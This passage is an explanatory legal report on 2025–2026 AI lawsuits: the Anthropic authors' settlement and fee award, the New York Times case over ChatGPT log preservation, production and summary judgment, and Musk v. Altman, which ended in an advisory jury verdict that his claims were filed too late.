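Class members give up their claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025, including copying for training. They keep any claims over what the company does after that date and over Claude's outputs from any date, so the owner of a listed book could still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of it.

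Martínez-Olguín was also strict about deadlines. She rejected a late opt-out from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, because the settlement's administrator had mailed him three notices. But she made an exception for a Spanish-speaking writer in Mexico who had suffered a stroke, and for the writer's nephew and co-author.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. At their normal hourly rates, their past and expected work came to about $27.1 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded 3.75 times that, or $101.6 million, and held back a tenth of it until they account for how the money was distributed. After fees, expenses, a reserve for administration and $15,000 for each of the three class representatives, about $1.38 billion remains. That is roughly $2,855 per listed work, before interest, and authors usually have to share it with their publishers.

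Objectors had 30 days to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. It is unclear whether any did.

### Keeping the ChatGPT logs

In New York, the plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe, so they need its past answers as evidence. OpenAI stores conversations as output logs, but it normally deleted a conversation within 30 days if the user asked. The publishers feared that these deletions were destroying evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

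On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. It asked Stein to overturn the order, and he refused in June. As the district judge, Stein could overturn an order about evidence from Wang, a magistrate judge, only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

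The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and preserve new ones from some accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers say the order came too late and OpenAI did not fully obey it. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that some deletions continued after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its data. Its witness, Vincent Monaco, declared in May 2025 that OpenAI would need to build a custom system to search the logs. The publishers say he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had already run such searches, though the public version of their motion blacks out much of his testimony.

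They want Stein's court to tell the jury that the logs contained, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. Such an instruction would be a severe penalty because it would settle one of the main factual disputes against OpenAI. The motion was still pending in September.

### Handing over the logs

The preservation order did not give the publishers access to the logs, so they also needed OpenAI to produce them. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed to involve the publishers' work. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and she later refused to reconsider, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

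OpenAI appealed to Stein. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in November, it argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. A second brief, filed in December and also titled *Memorandum of Law* (2025), called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a US district court had ever required.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He agreed with her that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to fair use, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring her to choose the option that burdened users' privacy least.

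The conversations without copied text have since been most useful to OpenAI. Its expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%, which the company now cites as evidence that copying is extremely rare. OpenAI could not have calculated that rate from search results alone. The publishers say the earlier deletions skewed the sample, so they want the court to bar OpenAI from using it at all.

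On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a larger set of 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Consistent with that figure, OpenAI's later court filing refers to a total of 108 million conversations, in which the parties' experts had initially identified 68 alleged cases of copying, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

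### The authors' case for summary judgment

In September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the authors and the publishers asked Stein for summary judgment. He may find the California rulings and the Third Circuit's decision on Westlaw persuasive, but they do not bind him.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that training extracts general patterns of language, and that ChatGPT does not give users a substitute for the authors' books. OpenAI's expert found text from those books in 0.00007% of the 20 million conversations, or about 14 of them. The authors' expert tried to extract text with more than 5.3 million prompts, sent through an interface for software developers. His longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. That is far more than the 50 words that were the most anyone could extract from Llama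 in *Kadrey*, but far less than the 16% of a book that the Second Circuit tolerated in the Google Books case.

OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from LibGen. It wants Stein to treat the downloading and training as one use, as Chhabria did, and says it never built a general-purpose library like Anthropic's. The authors want him to judge each copy separately, as Alsup did. According to Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), one of the employees who downloaded LibGen books for OpenAI was Ben Mann, who later did the same at Anthropic. The authors' motion covers 194 works, for which the maximum statutory damages would be $29.1 million, but they hope to represent a class. If Stein agrees with them about the downloads and certifies a class, OpenAI would face the same kind of pressure to settle as Anthropic did.

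The authors also argue market dilution, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had neglected. They say OpenAI's models can write a competing book in minutes because the models learned from books like theirs. OpenAI takes Alsup's view that this is ordinary competition. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no statistically significant difference. His study left out some books because they sold too little, so it is weaker evidence about the obscure authors whom Chhabria considered most at risk.

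But the authors may have the same problem as the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. OpenAI says the authors have no statistical analysis of their own. Stein has also struck a research paper on dilution and an expert report based on it, after the plaintiffs chose not to oppose OpenAI's request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

The authors' claim for lost license fees may do better in New York than it did in California, where both judges rejected it. They rely on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit counted lost fees against a company that had photocopied journal articles when it could have used an existing licensing system. AI companies now license some books and news, which strengthens the comparison. OpenAI cites a later Second Circuit decision, *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), which held that copyright owners cannot demand fees for a transformative use. If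 Stein finds training as transformative as Alsup and Chhabria did, *Bill Graham* will probably matter more.

### The news case and the government's view

OpenAI's brief against the publishers, another *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), relies on the principle that nobody owns facts. It cites Stein's own 2025 decision that bullet-point summaries of news articles did not infringe copyright. It also says that more than 95% of the Times articles at issue appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Someone who learns about an old event from ChatGPT is unlikely to cancel a subscription to today's paper.

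The age of the articles helps OpenAI less on "grounding", in which ChatGPT looks up web pages to answer a question, because those pages can be current news. OpenAI says it takes only facts from them, and that publishers gave implied permission by not using robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The Times waited nearly a year after OpenAI announced the feature before blocking it. Still, treating silence as consent would make publishers responsible for keeping track of every company's web crawler.

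The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied their work at several stages, from collecting articles to producing answers, and that the resulting products compete with news sites. They also argue that AI-generated articles could dilute the market for their work, quoting Chhabria's remark that news may be especially vulnerable. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, PPC Land reported. That is an estimate of the cost of flooding the market, not of how many readers the publishers have lost. OpenAI's economist found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on people's visits to the publishers' websites. The publishers respond that OpenAI bears the burden of proving there was no harm.

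In early September the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a lawsuit between other parties. The department supported OpenAI's fair-use defense and rejected the dilution theory. The statement does not bind Stein, and according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the publishers asked him to give it "little weight".

On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Association of American Publishers, the Writers Guilds and the economist Joseph Stiglitz were among those supporting the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Some prominent copyright scholars, including Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag, supported neither side.

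The publishers first sought summary judgment on grounding and outputs only against Microsoft, because they wanted a decision on their sanctions motion before pursuing those claims against OpenAI. In November, Stein gave them until the 25th to file against OpenAI too, with the last brief due on 18 December. He had not set a date for oral argument when the main motions were filed. This schedule makes a complete ruling before 2027 unlikely.

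## Gonzalez Rogers and Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In the case before Gonzalez Rogers, he alleges that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, betrayed the charitable purpose of his gift by moving OpenAI's staff and technology into a for-profit business, in which Microsoft invested $13 billion. OpenAI says that it never promised him it would stay a nonprofit, that his money came without conditions, and that he sued to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

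The case is formally *Musk v. Altman*. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed the federal suit on 5 August. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed on 14 November, made 26 claims, including racketeering, false advertising and antitrust violations.

The most important claim was breach of charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose behind the gift. State attorneys general normally police charities, so not every donation to a nonprofit creates a trust that the donor can enforce. In April 2025 California's attorney general refused to let Musk and his co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, sue on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore had to show that he had attached a specific purpose to his own gifts.

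### From the injunction to summary judgment

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case continued. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. She called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which was too uncertain for an injunction but enough for a trial. She offered to hold one that autumn, citing the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk's lawyer accepted. She later scheduled the trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. The trial started in late April.

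On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's racketeering claims, partly because he had not identified a distinct injury caused by racketeering, but she allowed him to amend them, according to Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025). He included them again in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) three weeks later. In August she dismissed the rewritten claims without leave to amend. His claims of fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment survived.

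The same August order, which The American Bazaar quotes, let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed. OpenAI accuses Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" through lawsuits, social media and the press. It also says he made a "sham bid" for its assets, according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. Musk and other investors had offered $97.4 billion for them in February 2025. Gonzalez Rogers decided only that OpenAI's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Later that month, a magistrate judge told OpenAI it would have to wait for more evidence about the bid, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

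OpenAI and Microsoft then asked for summary judgment. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This case is going to trial" (Swift, 2026, *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial*). In her written ruling on 15 January, she found the evidence about the alleged trust unclear (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*), which is a reason to hold a trial.

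OpenAI also argued that Musk could not sue over the gifts because he had sent the money through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this, reasoning that such a rule would make a large number of charitable trusts harder to enforce. Wealthy donors often give through funds set up for that purpose. If donors who used these funds could not sue, a charity could ignore the conditions on many of its largest gifts unless an attorney general chose to act.

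Gonzalez Rogers's ruling narrowed the claims against Microsoft. She had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence the company had received the kind of benefit Musk needed to prove. The unjust enrichment claim that later went to the jury named only Altman, Brockman and two OpenAI entities. Microsoft still faced a claim that it had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust. To win on that claim, Musk first had to prove the breach.

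### The evidence the jury could hear

Before a trial, each side can ask the judge to exclude evidence that is unreliable or unfairly prejudicial. Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided most of these requests in Musk's case in *Pretrial Order No. 2* on 25 March 2026.

OpenAI wanted to tell the jury that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated its restructuring in 2025 and had not objected. That might have persuaded jurors, since attorneys general are responsible for protecting charities. Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had negotiated with the two offices, but not what the offices had decided or what the negotiations covered. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the decisions. California's agreement with OpenAI also stated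 that it had "no impact on any other case".

She took a similar approach to the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. She also rejected Musk's attempt to exclude evidence about xAI, because she considered its corporate structure and competition with OpenAI highly relevant to his credibility and financial motives.

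Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider disruption.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.
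- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three opinions. OpenAI objected that Russell had not examined its own safety practices, but she thought his opinions could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She excluded the fourth because Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without analyzing them, and an expert cannot simply pass on what others have said outside court. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt the estimates as his own. She also thought the numbers would prejudice the jury far more than they would inform it.

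Her ruling on Musk's damages expert was more favorable to him. The expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He considered Musk's share of the funding before he left in 2018, the stake the founders had proposed for Musk in a 2017 draft ownership table, Musk's current stake in xAI, and his nonfinancial contributions. The defendants argued that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the estimate, saying she did not have to agree with it to do so. She reasoned that startups are hard to value, that the facts were unusual, and that the defendants could challenge Wazzan's choice of factors in front of the jury.

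The estimate still looks weak. Musk's stake in xAI reflects what he built and negotiated there years later, so it is poor evidence of how much of OpenAI's value he created. The 2017 table recorded a proposal the founders never agreed to. No court has ruled on whether the estimate was right, because the trial ended before anyone decided what the defendants might owe.

### Why the jury was advisory

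American law distinguishes legal claims, such as most claims for damages, from equitable ones, such as claims about trusts. Parties generally have a right to a jury only on legal claims, and the judge decides equitable ones. A federal judge can use an advisory jury for equitable claims and then adopt or reject its verdict.

On 24 April 2026, the last working day before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims, which Fortune (2026) described as an effort to "streamline" the case. The remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, through which Musk wanted the defendants to give up profits they had made from the alleged breach. Dropping fraud simplified the case, but it probably also removed Musk's best argument for a binding verdict, because fraud is ordinarily a legal claim and the remaining claims were equitable.

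Gonzalez Rogers had also split the trial into two phases, liability and remedies, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The jury would advise her on whether the defendants were liable. The second phase, on what they should pay or change, would matter only if they were. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion, about 3,500 times his donations, and asked that it go to OpenAI's charitable arm. At a hearing on 17 April, Gonzalez Rogers criticized both sides' "constantly shifting" positions and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk had requested, according to *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (Atkins, 2026).

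### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April. The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony, starting with Musk. His evidence for a charitable trust came largely from messages he exchanged with Altman in 2015, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

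The defendants argued that such messages were too vague to create a trust. They also pointed out that OpenAI had spent Musk's money years earlier. Musk's case therefore depended on the claim that the staff and technology his donations had helped pay for were charitable assets, and that OpenAI had handed them to the for-profit. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit had received a stake, now worth about $200 billion, in the business, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That is a good answer to the complaint that the charity lost money. It is a weaker answer if Musk attached a condition about how OpenAI would develop AI, because the nonprofit could have become rich and still abandoned the purpose of his gift.

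Each side also attacked the other's motives. Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's stake in the for-profit, worth about $30 billion, and Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes on how he might make a billion dollars, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI in New York demanded the journal after excerpts became public in Musk's case. OpenAI's lawyers presented Musk as a disappointed rival. In 2017 he and the other founders had discussed creating a for-profit entity but disagreed over whether he would control it. He resigned from the board in February 2018.

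Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from arguing at length about AI safety and did not let them respond to jurors' questions about it. Outside the jury's presence, she said that Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space". She also said that a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI's harm to humanity, but "that is not this trial".

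### The deadline

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench.

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Each period began when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong, so a claim was too late if its period began before a cut-off date, counted back from the complaint. The cut-off for Microsoft is later because it is counted back from the amended complaint of November 2024.

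| Claim | Defendants | Complaint | Limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI Group PBC | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for every claim against OpenAI, but the two-year limit for unjust enrichment makes the cut-off for that claim August 2022.

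Musk said he realized only in late 2022 that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust, when he learned of a new $10 billion deal with Microsoft. The deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology and a larger long-term stake. If the jury had believed him, he would have met all three deadlines. OpenAI offered evidence that he knew about its change of status by 2021. Musk's account makes the most sense if he had accepted a limited for-profit arm and the new deal turned it into something different. But he had taken part in the 2017 talks about a for-profit, which made it harder to argue that he had no reason to look into OpenAI's plans sooner.

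One of the March rulings had already limited Musk's evidence on this point. Musk wanted to use posts that a former OpenAI executive wrote when leaving the company in May 2024 to show that Musk had no reason to discover the change earlier. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the posts as irrelevant because Musk had already told the court that he reached his conclusion and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

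The verdict form had eight questions, and the jury answered two. Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors ticked "yes" when asked whether the charitable trust claim was too late and "yes" again for unjust enrichment. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the rest. The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, although some reports described it as clearing OpenAI of the breach. It also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which accused Musk of misconduct in trying to hire away its employees for a rival business. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others. The remedies phase, which had already begun, stopped.

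### Musk's criticism and the appeal

Musk said that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, only "WHEN they did it". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said overwhelming evidence showed that the suit was "an after-the-fact contrivance by a competitor", as quoted in *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

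Musk is right that nobody ruled on his main accusation. But both sides had argued for three weeks over the facts of when the alleged wrong happened and when he should have noticed it. The "fig leaf" charge is harder to support. The final decision did belong to Gonzalez Rogers, but she had twice let the case go forward when she could have delayed or ended it, first by offering an early trial and then by denying summary judgment. She said after the verdict that she had always intended to accept the jury's decision, and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

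Gonzalez Rogers also suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An appeals court accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but it decides questions of law for itself. Musk would therefore have a better chance if he could show that she used the wrong legal test for when the time began to run, or gave the jury the wrong instructions about it.

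The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though using a jury helps make the result legitimate, the law professor Shari Diamond says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings, and the Ninth Circuit would review those. Gonzalez Rogers told the parties that she would put the dismissal in a brief written ruling. It is unclear whether she has issued it.

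Musk said in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A party normally cannot appeal until the trial judge has resolved every claim, so his lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal the verdict immediately. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether she has granted permission or Musk has appealed.

### The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk's antitrust claims challenge the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft under California's Cartwright Act and two sections of the federal Clayton Act. One section forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and the other limits when one person can serve on the boards of competing companies. Musk doesn't have to prove that his donations created a trust to win these claims, so they could continue even if the May verdict stands.

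In July 2026, Musk won an order from Gonzalez Rogers that could lead her to consider his antitrust claims, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). The order did not establish that the claims are strong. Swift and Wilts doubted that the claims would succeed, because Gonzalez Rogers had been skeptical of them and because of Microsoft's defense at trial.

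OpenAI's counterclaims also remained unresolved after the verdict. To win them, OpenAI would have to prove that Musk's lawsuits, public attacks and $97.4 billion bid were unlawful business practices. The jury's finding that he sued too late does not prove that he sued in bad faith. It is unclear whether OpenAI is still pursuing the counterclaims.
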